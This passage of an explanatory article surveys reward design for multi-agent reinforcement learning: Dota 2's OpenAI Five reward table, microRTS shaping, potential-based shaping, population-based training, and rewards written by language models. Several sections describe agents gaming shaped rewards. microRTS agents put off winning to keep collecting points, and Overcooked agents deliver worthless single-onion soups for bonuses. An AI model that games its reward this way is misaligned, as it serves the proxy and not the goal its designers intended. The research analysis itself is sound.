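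Pong offers some support for the idea that rivals improve skill. In the journal version, an agent trained against another learner beat one trained against the game's built-in opponent by an average of 21 to 2. But both had trained competitively, so the result shows the value of an opponent that learns and does not compare competition with cooperation.

### Why a shared reward is harder to learn from

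A shared reward can fail to produce cooperation when the signal is noisy, even if cooperating would earn every agent more. Such noise probably held back the agents in Cleanup. Suppose one of two ways of gathering earns an agent 1 point more per episode, but the agent's score also varies for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The agent needs to try each way in 8 × 3² = 72 episodes for the difference to be twice its standard error.

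Now suppose four agents add up their scores, and each score varies independently by the same amount. The better way still earns 1 point more, but the total has four times the variance, so the agent needs 288 episodes of each. With 100 agents it needs 7,200. Averaging the scores instead of adding them doesn't help, because it shrinks the 1-point difference along with the noise.

The linear growth in this example matches a more general result. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case, the number of examples needed to learn from a global reward alone grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. For some algorithms that also use local rewards, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents.

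*Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a separate adaptation of the game. Under a shared reward, the average return per agent fell as the group grew to four agents. The differences were smaller under individual rewards, which suggests that the shared reward's noisy signal is one cause. Agents with individual rewards also collected less food, water and stone as the group grew, so competition for resources is probably another cause. All groups earned less than 15% of the maximum reward.

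Delayed rewards can add to the problem. Al Omari and colleagues also built a cooperative version in which a miner, a forager and a warrior depend on each other's supplies. The three shared all rewards, yet most trained agents died of thirst or hunger, since fetching water affects an agent's health only many steps later. Returns rose noticeably when the researchers added 0.1 points for each unit of food or water gained and deducted 0.1 for each unit lost. The agents already had a reason to stay alive, but the extra reward gave them earlier feedback on which actions helped.

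The learning algorithm also affects cooperation. *Simple Tag* is a game in which several predators chase one prey. In *Investigation of independent reinforcement learning algorithms in multi-agent environments*, the predators failed to cooperate when they learned independently but succeeded when trained with MAPPO, a method that pools information about all agents during training. But more cooperation doesn't guarantee a higher return. In the three-role version of Craftax, agents trained with MAPPO traded the most but had the lowest return of the three methods tested.

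A low score under a shared reward is therefore poor evidence that sharing removes the incentive to work, because the agents may not have learned what their own actions contribute. This matters less when few agents share a reward that arrives promptly, as with the joint capture in Wolfpack. Designers can also start with mostly individual rewards and increase the shared part during training, as OpenAI did in the video game Dota 2 with a weight called "team spirit".

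### A larger total, divided less equally

A shared reward did increase the group's total in a small experiment by Maisonhaute and colleagues. Three agents repeatedly chose between sites with limited stock, where a unit was worth 0, 3, 5 or 30 points, and travel carried a small penalty. They could not attack each other. Each agent learned a table of values instead of training a neural network, and the researchers ran every reward scheme with ten seeds.

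When every agent received the average of all three rewards, the group earned the highest total and collected the most resources. The agents' earnings also became more unequal, with one agent always collecting the least valuable resource that still gave a reward. When each agent kept its own reward, the total was lowest but the agents earned similar amounts. Mixing an agent's own reward with that of the worst-off agent gave much the same result. A penalty for requesting too many resources produced a total between the highest and lowest, with two agents competing for the best resource and the third taking the second best.

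A simplified version shows why. Suppose each of the three rewarding sites supplies one unit per step, agents at the same site are equally likely to get it, and travel is free:

| Where the agents go | Total per step | Average income of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| All three to the 30-point site | 30 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Two to the 30-point site, one to the 5-point site | 35 | 15, 15, 5 |
| One to each site | 38 | 30, 5, 3 |

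An agent that keeps its own reward would rather join the crowd for 10 points than collect 5 alone. If the agents average their rewards, the one at the 3-point site receives 12.7 points like everybody else, and leaving would lower its reward. The agents therefore learn from identical rewards even though they collect unequal amounts. That inequality would matter little if the simulation represents a team of robots with one owner, but a great deal if it represents people who keep what they gather.

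The way a designer combines agents' rewards can change how they treat each other. *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath, 2022) used a table of weights to set how much each agent counts every other agent's reward. Two fast agents and a slow one had to reach landmarks. When each agent counted only its own reward, the fast agents learned to push the slow one out of the way if necessary. When all the agents counted each other's rewards equally, the fast agents earned less, but one learned to push the slow agent towards a landmark before going to its own.

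Here sharing made the outcome more equal, possibly because Haeri and colleagues multiplied the rewards instead of adding them. A product is close to zero if any one agent gets almost nothing, so agents have a strong reason to help whoever is worst off. Haeri and colleagues report that the product worked much better than a weighted sum in their experiments. For the average incomes in the table above, the product is 1,000 for the first row, 1,125 for the second and 450 for the third. The most unequal division has the highest sum but the lowest product, even though both measures count every agent's reward equally.

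## Reward tables tuned for winning: Dota 2 and microRTS

In the simulations described so far, designers had no outside standard for the right balance between fighting and gathering. Williams, for example, chose rewards that produced a mix he judged balanced. In strategy games, designers can use winning as the standard. Fighting and gathering are both means of winning, so a designer can test a set of reward weights by training agents with it and counting how often they win.

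### OpenAI Five's reward table

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a powerful character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base. Heroes become stronger by collecting gold and experience, which they get by killing enemy heroes and creeps, the weak computer-controlled fighters that march towards each base.

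*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a team of agents that learned mostly by playing against itself. In April 2019 the team beat the reigning world champions in both games of a match, and it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per hero, so the researchers used reward shaping and gave points for many events besides winning. They chose the points once, at the start of the project, based on what team members knew about the game, and made only minor changes later:

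| Event | Points | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | Hero |
| Spending one unit of gold on items | 0.0006 | Hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | Hero |
| Last hit (the blow that kills a creep) | −0.16 | Hero |
| Deny (killing a friendly creep before the enemy can) | 0.15 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
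| Change in health, from zero to full | 2 | Hero |
| Change in mana (energy for spells), from zero to full | 0.75 | Hero |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Unlocking stronger creeps ("megas") | 4 | Team |
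| Change in the ancient's health, from zero to full | 5 | Team |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Hero |

Each of the five heroes receives the full amount of any team reward, so a win earns them 25 points in total. A hero reward goes only to the hero involved.

### Rewards that count one event twice

The entry of −0.6 for killing an enemy hero is a correction rather than a penalty for fighting. It lowers the total reward for a kill, which also earns a lot of gold and experience that the table rewards separately. The entry of −0.16 for last hits works in the same way. It brings the total for a last hit down to about 0.4 points, so the gold and experience must be worth about 0.56.

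Berner and colleagues give no such total for killing a hero. Suppose a kill brings 250 gold and 150 experience. The hero then receives

0.006 × 250 + 0.002 × 150 − 0.6 = 1.2 points

With a last hit as the unit of the main task, the combat-to-task ratio in this example is 1.2/0.4 = 3. The ratio doesn't use the two events' negative entries in the reward table because those are only corrections.

Other events also count more than once. A hero earns points for gaining gold and a tenth as many for spending it. Destroying the ancient earns points for the health it loses and again for the win. Double counting does no harm if the designer adds up all the rewards an event triggers, but it makes individual entries in the table misleading.

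Health affects the reward for fighting too. The health formula is curved, so a hero loses more points for the same injury when it is already weak. Dropping from full health to 90% loses it 0.10 points, while dropping from 10% to zero loses it 0.44, plus 1 point for dying. A healthy hero therefore loses few points by exchanging attacks, while a wounded one has good reason to retreat.

### The enemy's rewards and the game clock

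The researchers made all rewards zero-sum by subtracting the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If one team wins and each of its heroes gets 5 points, each hero on the other team gets −5, although the table has no entry for losing.

A team then gains from gathering only if it gathers more than its rival. If every hero in the game collects 1,000 gold, each earns 6 points and loses 6 through the subtraction. Keeping gold away from the enemy is worth as much to a team as collecting it, so some indirect benefits of combat become direct ones. If a dead hero misses out on 300 gold, its team's average falls by 0.36 points, and each of its five opponents gains that amount. The subtraction also prevents the problem in the competitive version of Craftax, where two agents could both gain reward by hitting each other.

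A second adjustment multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes since the game began. Rewards shrink to 60% of their original size after 10 minutes, 36% after 20 and about 10% after 45. Heroes become much more powerful during a game and can eventually kill many creeps with a single stroke, so late events would otherwise dominate what the agents learn. The adjustment also changes the value of winning relative to everything else. At the start, a win earns a hero as much as 833 gold. After 45 minutes it earns as much as 8,300 gold.

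Discounting works in the opposite direction early in the game. Berner and colleagues describe the discount factor by a horizon, the length of a time step divided by 1 − γ. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 30 minutes away is worth about 0.0002 points, less than one unit of gold, so early decisions depend almost entirely on the other rewards in the table. The researchers raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during training. At 840 seconds, the same win is worth about 0.6 points, or nearly 100 gold. When they resumed training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest horizons they tried (6 to 12 minutes).

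### Team spirit

OpenAI Five's designers also had to decide how much each hero should care about its teammates' rewards. They used a weight τ called team spirit:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is what hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the team's average, and rᵢ is the reward from which the hero learns. Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2:

| Team spirit τ | Hero that earned 10 | Each of the other four | Team total |
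|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Team spirit (τ) redistributes points among heroes without changing the total, but it changes how much a hero's own kills are worth relative to a team event such as destroying a tower. A hero keeps a share 1 − 0.8τ of the points from its own kills, which is 76% at τ = 0.3 and 20% at τ = 1, while it always gets the full reward for a tower. Raising τ from 0.3 to 1 therefore reduces the value of a hero's own kills relative to towers by a factor of almost four. It also gives the hero a larger share of the points from its teammates' kills, which makes helping with them more attractive.

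The researchers raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during OpenAI Five's training. They ultimately wanted heroes to act for the good of the whole team, but a shared reward is a noisier signal of what each hero contributed. Starting with a low value let heroes first learn to move, aim and fight on their own.

Short training runs support starting with a low team spirit. A value of 0 worked best at the very beginning, but runs with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best late in training but did not test this separately. In a second full run, called Rerun, team spirit rose only from 0.3 to 0.8. Rerun beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games, so that level of play did not require a value of 1. The two runs differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that 0.8 is better.

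### How the agents balanced fighting and gathering

Early in training, OpenAI Five favoured large group fights over collecting resources. It could win in under 20 minutes if the first fights went well, but it could not recover if they didn't, and it lost some games after more than 45 minutes. Later versions still relied on group fights when ahead, but avoided fights and gathered resources when behind. These descriptions come from human players' comments, and Berner and colleagues caution that the rewards probably influenced the style of play.

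The points in the table changed very little over this period, while the agents' skill, team spirit and discount factor changed a great deal. Any of these could have shifted the balance between fighting and gathering, so a reward table alone doesn't determine how much agents fight. Better agents can also choose between the two based on the situation, which an average number of fights per game wouldn't show.

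At one stage, all five heroes stayed together in one lane, one of the three paths that connect the bases, and fought any enemy who came near. This earned more reward in the short term but left the resources in the other two lanes to the enemy. To prevent this, the researchers assigned heroes to lanes and deducted 0.15 points for every second spent elsewhere. Seven seconds in the wrong lane reduced a hero's reward more than dying did. Yet in a later comparison, agents trained without the penalty learned about as well, so it may not have been needed.

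Another test removed all rewards except those for winning and losing. Agents trained this way reached 155 on OpenAI's skill scale, where random play scores 0, a simple scripted opponent about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. They learned much more slowly than agents with the full table and played the early game less well, but they learned to coordinate fights towards the end. The experiment was small and used a much longer horizon of one hour.

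A change to the network can make it win more often without earning more reward under the table. A team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero raised its win rate against the unchanged version to about 55%. Its average reward stayed about the same, which is probably why training hadn't found the improvement.

With an enormous amount of training, the weights were good enough to produce agents that beat the world champions. The researchers never trained full-scale agents on other reward tables, so the win doesn't show that these weights were the best. Another table might have produced equally strong agents that fought less.

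### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Designers add rewards for kills and gold to speed up learning, at the risk of changing what is worth learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of added reward that avoids this risk. The designer gives every state of the world a number Φ, called its potential. When the world moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

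F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. Over an episode of T steps, almost all the extra rewards cancel out:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the designer sets the potential of the last state to zero, only −Φ(first state) remains. The agent can't influence this number, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

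For example, suppose the potential is 10 for each rival that is out of play, a kill removes a rival for 40 steps, and γ is 0.99. The agent gains 9.9 points when it kills the rival, then loses 0.1 points on each step that the rival remains out and 10 points when the rival returns. Discounted back to the moment of the kill, these losses total exactly 9.9, so they cancel the gain. The immediate reward still gives an agent early in training a sign that the kill may have been useful.

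A flat bonus of 10 points per kill has no such repayment, so an agent can profit from making the same kill again and again. It may even put off winning. Suppose a win earns 5 points and ends the game, and each kill earns a flat 1 point. An agent that could win now can instead spend 50 steps on one more kill and win afterwards. It gains from the delay if

γ⁵⁰ × (1 + 5) > 5

which is true for any discount factor above about 0.996. An impatient agent would finish the game and a patient one would prolong it, although the bonus is only a fifth of the reward for winning.

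Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every possible world, except one that only rescales the original rewards. A flat kill bonus may still be harmless in a particular game, for example if all kills happen on the way to victory, but the designer has to check each game.

OpenAI's researchers modelled their table loosely on potential-based shaping and acknowledge that its guarantees don't apply. Some entries come close to a potential. For example, a hero that loses health and then recovers it ends up with roughly the same score. But a hero keeps its points for gold after spending or losing the gold, and every reward except the one for winning shrinks over time, which also departs from potential-based shaping.

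With several agents there is no single best policy to preserve. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to this case by showing that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies from which no agent can gain by switching on its own. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) gives a proof that allows each player its own potential, and shows that other forms of added reward can change the equilibria in some games. These proofs assume that potentials stay fixed during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) set out to remove that restriction in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. *ARMS* (2026) gives a different guarantee for deterministic games in which the new rewards rank all possible courses of play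 in the same order as the old ones.

Shaping that is guaranteed to keep a game's equilibria can still change how agents behave. In the Stag Hunt, it leaves both equilibria in place but can lead learners to one instead of the other. Even a correctly built potential could therefore change how much agents fight in a game with a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee also leaves open whether shaping speeds up learning or slows it down.

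### microRTS: paid to prepare for a fight

Few researchers can afford training on the scale of OpenAI Five. Many use microRTS, a small strategy game in which two players harvest resources, build barracks, produce workers and combat units, and try to destroy each other. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, and Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, used similar rewards for the full game:

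| Event | Huang and Ontañón | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | 10 |
| Losing | None | −10 |
| Harvesting a resource | 1 | 1 |
| Returning a resource to base | 1 | None |
| Producing a worker | 1 | 1 |
| Constructing a building | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Each valid attack | 1 | 1 |
| Producing a combat unit | 7 | 4 |
| Moving closer to the enemy base | 0.2 per unit of distance | None |

Both schemes reward an attack as much as harvesting a resource, so the combat-to-task ratio is 1. Producing a combat unit earns more than either. In the 2020 scheme, producing one combat unit earns more than winning the game, and in the 2021 scheme, producing three does. An agent also earns points twice from the same resources, first for harvesting them and again for producing units with them.

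Huang and Ontañón trained agents against a weak opponent that acted mostly at random. Agents with the shaped rewards learned useful skills, such as producing workers and attacking enemy units, but did not learn to win quickly. In a typical game, the agent had still not won after 6,000 time steps. Winning would have stopped it from earning more points for harvesting, producing and attacking.

In a simpler task, the goal was only to produce combat units. Agents with shaped rewards harvested every resource on the map before they began producing units, probably because rewards for harvesting were the easiest to find. In a real match, an early attack would have caught them without an army.

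Rewarding only wins did not solve the problem, because untrained agents hardly ever won. Huang and Ontañón therefore trained an auxiliary agent on the shaped rewards alongside a main agent that learned only from the true goal. At first, the main agent took 95% of its actions from the auxiliary agent, and these actions led it to situations where it could earn its own reward. In most versions of the method, they then gradually reduced this share to zero. Both agents learned from the same games, with a correction for actions that the other agent had chosen.

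The main agent nearly always learned to attack early with its workers, a fast way to beat a random opponent. In one example it was about to win after 440 time steps. On a scale from −1 for always losing to 1 for always winning, these were the averages over ten seeds:

| Training method | Average result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses only | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Shaped rewards | 0.08 | 0.17 |
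| Action guidance, long handover | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Action guidance, long handover, skipping games without reward | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Action guidance, short handover | −0.06 | 0.04 |

The best version clearly beat shaped rewards on average, but results varied widely between seeds, and that version depended on leaving out games in which the main agent had received no reward. The main agent failed to learn the full game when the handover was short. A long handover helped it there, but in the unit-production task it picked up the auxiliary agent's habit of harvesting everything first, so the shaped rewards could influence an agent that never received them.

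Huang and colleagues chose their weights by hand, with very little tuning. They avoided a larger reward for winning because very large rewards seemed to disrupt learning. Total shaped reward was similar across the four random seeds of a method, but the win rate could differ drastically. One way of controlling the units earned far more shaped reward than another because it harvested more efficiently and produced more barracks and combat units, but it won about as often.

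Their best agent still won 91% of its games against 13 other programs on one map. The researchers had picked each method's best seed by its wins and losses rather than its shaped reward. Training with shaped rewards can therefore produce strong players, but the shaped reward is a poor measure of their strength.

### From shaped rewards to wins alone

Designers can also start with shaped rewards and phase them out. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, which in 2023 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the annual microRTS competition. Its network separately predicted three kinds of reward: the shaped reward, the difference in the value of the two armies, and the result of the game. Training began with most of the weight on the first two and ended with most of it on the result.

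After this training, the agent won 91% of its games against the same set of programs but only 20% against CoacAI, the 2020 champion. Goodfriend trained it further, mainly on wins and losses, with half of its games against CoacAI and the 2021 champion. The agent then won about 90% of its games against each champion. The improvement can't be credited to the rewards alone, because the training opponents changed too. In later work, Goodfriend trained an agent without shaped rewards by first having it imitate existing programs.

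The MicroRTS AI Competition gives 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw, with no credit for harvesting or producing units. An agent that gathers well but never wins would get at most half the available points. In a separate contest for language models, the 2026 MicroRTS LLM Competition, entrants play against six reference programs, including CoacAI.

The case for rewarding only wins has become stronger as the cost of training has fallen. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better-than-human play in Generals.io, an online strategy game about capturing territory, from an agent that learned only from wins and losses in games against itself, which lasted about 730 turns on average. In a smaller comparison with four seeds per method, shaped rewards mostly saved training time. Agents trained with them led those rewarded only for winning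 by 150 Elo points after 24 hours, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games, and by 90 points, or about 63%, after 48 hours.

Without shaping, an earlier Generals.io agent that trained against itself learned an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The version trained with potential-based shaping beat the unshaped one in 71.9% of games. Potential-based shaping shouldn't change which policies are in equilibrium, so it probably changed which policy the agent learned in the available time. The newer agent's success without shaping suggests that rewarding only wins doesn't always lead to excessive aggression.

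Recent work on microRTS still combines rewards for winning with rewards for gathering, building, attacking and producing units. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) added separate rewards for obeying commands such as "produce heavy units" or "go on the offensive". Their system won 34% of its games against RAISocketAI, compared with 1% for an agent trained without commands. Each figure comes from a single training run.

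The added rewards did not always change behaviour. The agent met the criterion for obeying the offensive command 79% of the time, close to the target of 80%. But when Leenders and colleagues gave it different commands in the same situation, its army advanced no further under the offensive command than under the defensive one. They had mostly issued the offensive command in situations where the criterion was easy to meet anyway. Commands about which units to produce did work, and they could affect who won. Against CoacAI, the agent won all eight games when told to produce light units and lost all eight when told to produce heavy ones.

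## Weights chosen by automatic search: simulated soccer and capture the flag

The designers of the Dota 2 and microRTS agents wrote their reward tables by hand. A computer can also search for the weights during training if it has a way to compare them. Two DeepMind projects, one on simulated soccer and one on the video game mode capture the flag, compared weights by whether the agents trained with them won matches.

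### Population-based training

Both projects used population-based training, a method for tuning the settings of neural networks that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Applied to reward weights, it works as follows:

1. A population of agents starts with different reward weights.
2. The agents play matches with and against each other. Each learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from its own weighted reward.
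3. The results update each agent's skill rating, which predicts how often it would beat any other agent.
4. From time to time, the program compares an agent with another one picked at random. If the other is clearly stronger, the weaker agent copies its neural network and some or all of its weights.
5. The program changes some of the copied weights at random, for example by 20% up or down. The agent then trains for a while before the next comparison.

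Suppose an agent with a weight of 1 for tagging a rival keeps losing to an agent with a weight of 2. It copies the stronger agent, and a random change raises the copied weight to 2.4. If it now wins more often, other agents will copy it.

The search can use match results to decide which agents copy which others, because these don't depend on the reward weights. The agents' own reward totals wouldn't work, because an agent with larger weights would score higher for the same play.

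The method produces a schedule of weights rather than one fixed set. A weight that helps an agent early in training may hold it back later, so the final weights would not necessarily suit an agent starting from scratch.

### Soccer

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained 32 agents to play two-a-side soccer in a physics simulation. A match lasted up to 45 seconds and ended with the first goal. Players could not collide with each other, so the game had competition but no fighting. There were four rewards, each with its own weight:

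- a reward for scoring a goal
- a penalty for conceding one
- a reward for the player's speed towards the ball
- a reward for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal

Goals are rare when players move at random, so the researchers added the two speed rewards to help agents early in training. If an agent's expected win rate against another agent was below 47%, it copied that agent's whole network and had a 50% chance of copying each reward weight. Every reward weight then had a 10% chance of changing by 20%.

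In some versions, each reward also had its own discount factor, which evolved in the same way. The agent then maximised

w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₃G₃ + w₄G₄

where each G is the discounted sum of one kind of reward. Agents acted 20 times per second, so a goal 10 seconds away is 200 steps away. It counts for 13% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99 and 82% with 0.999. Separate factors let an agent plan far ahead for goals while treating speed towards the ball as a short-term matter.

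The weight on running towards the ball soon fell relative to the other weights. The penalty for conceding fell almost to zero early in training and rose again late, so the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend. The discount factors for goals scored, goals conceded and the ball's speed towards the goal rose, while agents came to value running towards the ball only over short periods.

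At first both teammates chased the ball, but later they spread out. Passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance, although the total number of passes stayed about the same. In a separate test, passing was clearly the better choice, and the teammate was on either the left or the right. In 100 runs of each version, an early snapshot of one agent made 0 successful passes in one version and 31 in the other, while a late snapshot made 76 and 56 respectively.

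Liu and colleagues conclude that agents can learn long-horizon team play from simple rewards that don't encourage cooperation by themselves, if a search tunes the weights. The two speed rewards fit that description, since an agent can earn them without its teammate. But teammates shared the rewards for goals, and the search moved weight towards those rewards, so the agents had a direct reason to cooperate.

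The comparisons support parts of this account. Copying began after 2 billion training steps, and agents then improved quickly. Adding the speed rewards let them beat a randomly acting opponent almost from the start. But no version had speed rewards with fixed weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much the agents gained from evolving those weights. The researchers repeated one experiment with three seeds and named two settings that evolved consistently, but neither was a reward weight.

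Separate discount factors had mixed results. Agents with separate factors reached a given standard after 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion and got the highest rating in a tournament among the trained teams. But against three outside teams, they ended up slightly worse than agents without separate factors. Among those three teams, A usually won or drew against B, B against C, and C against A, as in rock-paper-scissors. When results are circular like this, the win rate depends on which other agents are in the population, and so do the weights that the search favours.

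### Capture the flag

Capture the flag does include a form of combat. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) uses a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. A player can tag an opponent, which sends the opponent back to base after a delay and makes a flag carrier drop the flag. A tag can therefore benefit a player indirectly, as a hit can in Gathering.

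Each of 30 agents had its own weights for 13 events. The game's default points, which the researchers used for comparison, cover only six of them:

| Events | Default points | Sign of evolved weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures, picks up or returns a flag | 6, 1, 1 | Positive |
| Teammate captures, picks up or returns a flag | 5, 0, 0 | Positive |
| Agent tags an opponent with or without the flag | 2, 1 | Positive |
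| Opponents tag the agent with or without the flag | 0, 0 | Negative |
| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag | 0, 0, 0 | Negative |

The evolved weights started at random sizes between 0.1 and 10. When an agent copied a stronger one, each weight had a 5% chance of growing or shrinking by 20%, so about half of all copies kept all 13 weights unchanged. Because every change was a percentage, no weight could change sign, so the search could make tagging almost worthless but could not penalise it.

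Jaderberg and colleagues plotted the relative sizes of three weights across 450,000 games. The weight for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and shrank later. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled. Agents also defended their own base more towards the end, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

This may be because agents that have already learned to fetch flags need less encouragement to do so, which leaves more room for other rewards. It doesn't mean that a tag became twice as valuable for winning. In *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), agents trained with a reaction delay similar to a human's tagged opponents about as often as human players did, but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. Strong human players won only 21% of games against them.

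In the skill ratings from the same account, random play scores about 500. Agents rewarded only for winning stayed near that level. Agents that trained against copies of themselves with the default points did much better but remained below strong human players. The full system reached almost 1,600, well above strong human players.

That comparison overstates the effect of evolved rewards, because the full system also had a varied population of opponents and a network that worked at two speeds. A better comparison comes from a test without opponents, in which two teammates fetched as many flags as they could:

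| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Default points, self-play | 9 |
| Default points, population | 14 |
| Evolved weights, population | 23 |
| Evolved weights, population, two-speed network | 37 |

With the population and network unchanged, evolved weights raised the score from 14 to 23. This gain may come from giving feedback on more events rather than from better-chosen numbers, since the default points give no feedback on seven of the 13 events, while the evolved weights gave some on all of them. Testing another group with fixed weights of 1 or −1 for every event would separate the two explanations. There was nobody to tag, so the test provides no evidence about tagging.

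Jaderberg and colleagues list the search's greediness as a limitation. The search copies whatever wins now, so it may discard weights that would have led to better play later.

### Choosing what to select for

Williams used his own judgement to decide when the mix of building and fighting was balanced. Population-based training replaces that judgement with a rule, but somebody still has to choose the rule, and a different rule can lead to different behaviour in the same game.

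*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with the games Cleanup and Harvest. Five agents at a time collected apples worth 1 point each. Tagging another agent subtracted 1 point from the attacker and 50 from the victim. A small evolving network computed an additional reward for each agent from how much every player had recently earned.

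When the search selected these reward networks by each agent's own score, agents cooperated poorly. Groups in Cleanup earned about zero, the same as without the additional reward, and groups in Harvest did only moderately better than without it. When the search selected networks by the whole group's score, groups earned about as much as agents with a hand-designed dislike of inequality. Agents in Harvest also tagged each other less than they did when the search used individual scores.

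All five players in the group-selected version used the same reward network, so the selection rule was not the only difference. Selection by individual score also worked well if cooperative agents played mainly with each other. The drop in tagging is partly a direct result of the group-selection rule, because each tag lowers the group's total by 51 points, as much as losing 51 apples. Even with group selection, agents tagged more in Harvest when their additional reward depended on what others expected to earn rather than on what others had recently earned.

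A study of whether groups fight has no win rate by which to choose the weights. Selecting weights for the total reward of all groups favours peace when fights destroy more than they gain. If the search instead selects for victories over rival groups, it favours fighting to the extent that fighting helps a group win. A researcher could also set the search to find weights under which agents spend a quarter of their time fighting, but that share would then be an assumption of the study rather than a result.

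### Rewards written by language models

Recent searches for multi-agent rewards often use a language model to propose changes instead of making them at random. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) uses one model to diagnose problems in a cooperative foraging game and another to propose new shaping weights. It then compares each proposal with the current weights in short training runs, and a fixed rule adopts the proposal only if it improves the score on the original task. *GARDEN* (2026) develops a single reward program for a family of scenarios and reuses it unchanged in new ones.

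*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) reports tests in two kitchens from the cooking game Overcooked and in a foraging game where two agents must lift food together. In the kitchen called Forced Coordination, a counter separates two chefs, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns points.

The game's built-in shaping rewards gave agents 5 points for picking up any cooked soup. Agents trained with these rewards delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. None of the soups earned anything, and 386 contained a single onion.

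Urgun and Gungor had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol repair the rewards. A diagnostic program measured either which actions a reward encouraged or how it divided credit between the agents, depending on the game. The model used these measurements to rewrite the reward, and the search kept the version with the highest score on the original task. The researchers then trained new agents with five fresh seeds:

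| Reward | Forced Coordination | Second kitchen | Foraging (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Hand-designed | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Model given training statistics | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
| Model with tools, no diagnostics | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Model with tools and diagnostics | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

The model with diagnostics had the highest average in all three games, but some of its leads were uncertain. In Forced Coordination, the 95% interval for its advantage over the hand-designed reward was −8.8 to 50.3 points. After twice as much training, it scored 168.0 there, and the model given only training statistics scored 163.1. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once.

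Their clearest finding is that the way points are divided among agents can affect the team's score. In Forced Coordination, the repaired reward gave 4.5 points to the chef who put an onion in the pot and 1.5 to the chef who supplied it. When the researchers gave all 6 points to the chef at the pot, the team's shaping reward for the same events didn't change, but the average score fell from about 68 to 0.4 because the supplier stopped passing onions. The earlier example of a kill credited only to the last attacker has the same problem. The division makes no difference if all agents learn from one team reward instead of their own rewards.

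People still made important choices in this search. Urgun and Gungor designed the diagnostics separately for each game, and the search used the original task score to choose among the rewards. The agents had no rivals, so the search never had to balance rewards for fighting against rewards for another activity.

A search can also aim for variety. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) asked a language model for ten sets of shaping weights for Overcooked that would produce ten different policies, with performance as the second priority. A study of fighting could search the same way for weights that make groups peaceful, violent or something in between, without having to decide which is best.

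## What a result obtained with one set of weights can show

Most published results on fighting and gathering come from a single reward table, whether a person or a search program chose the numbers. Such a result can support some claims better than others.

### Four kinds of claim

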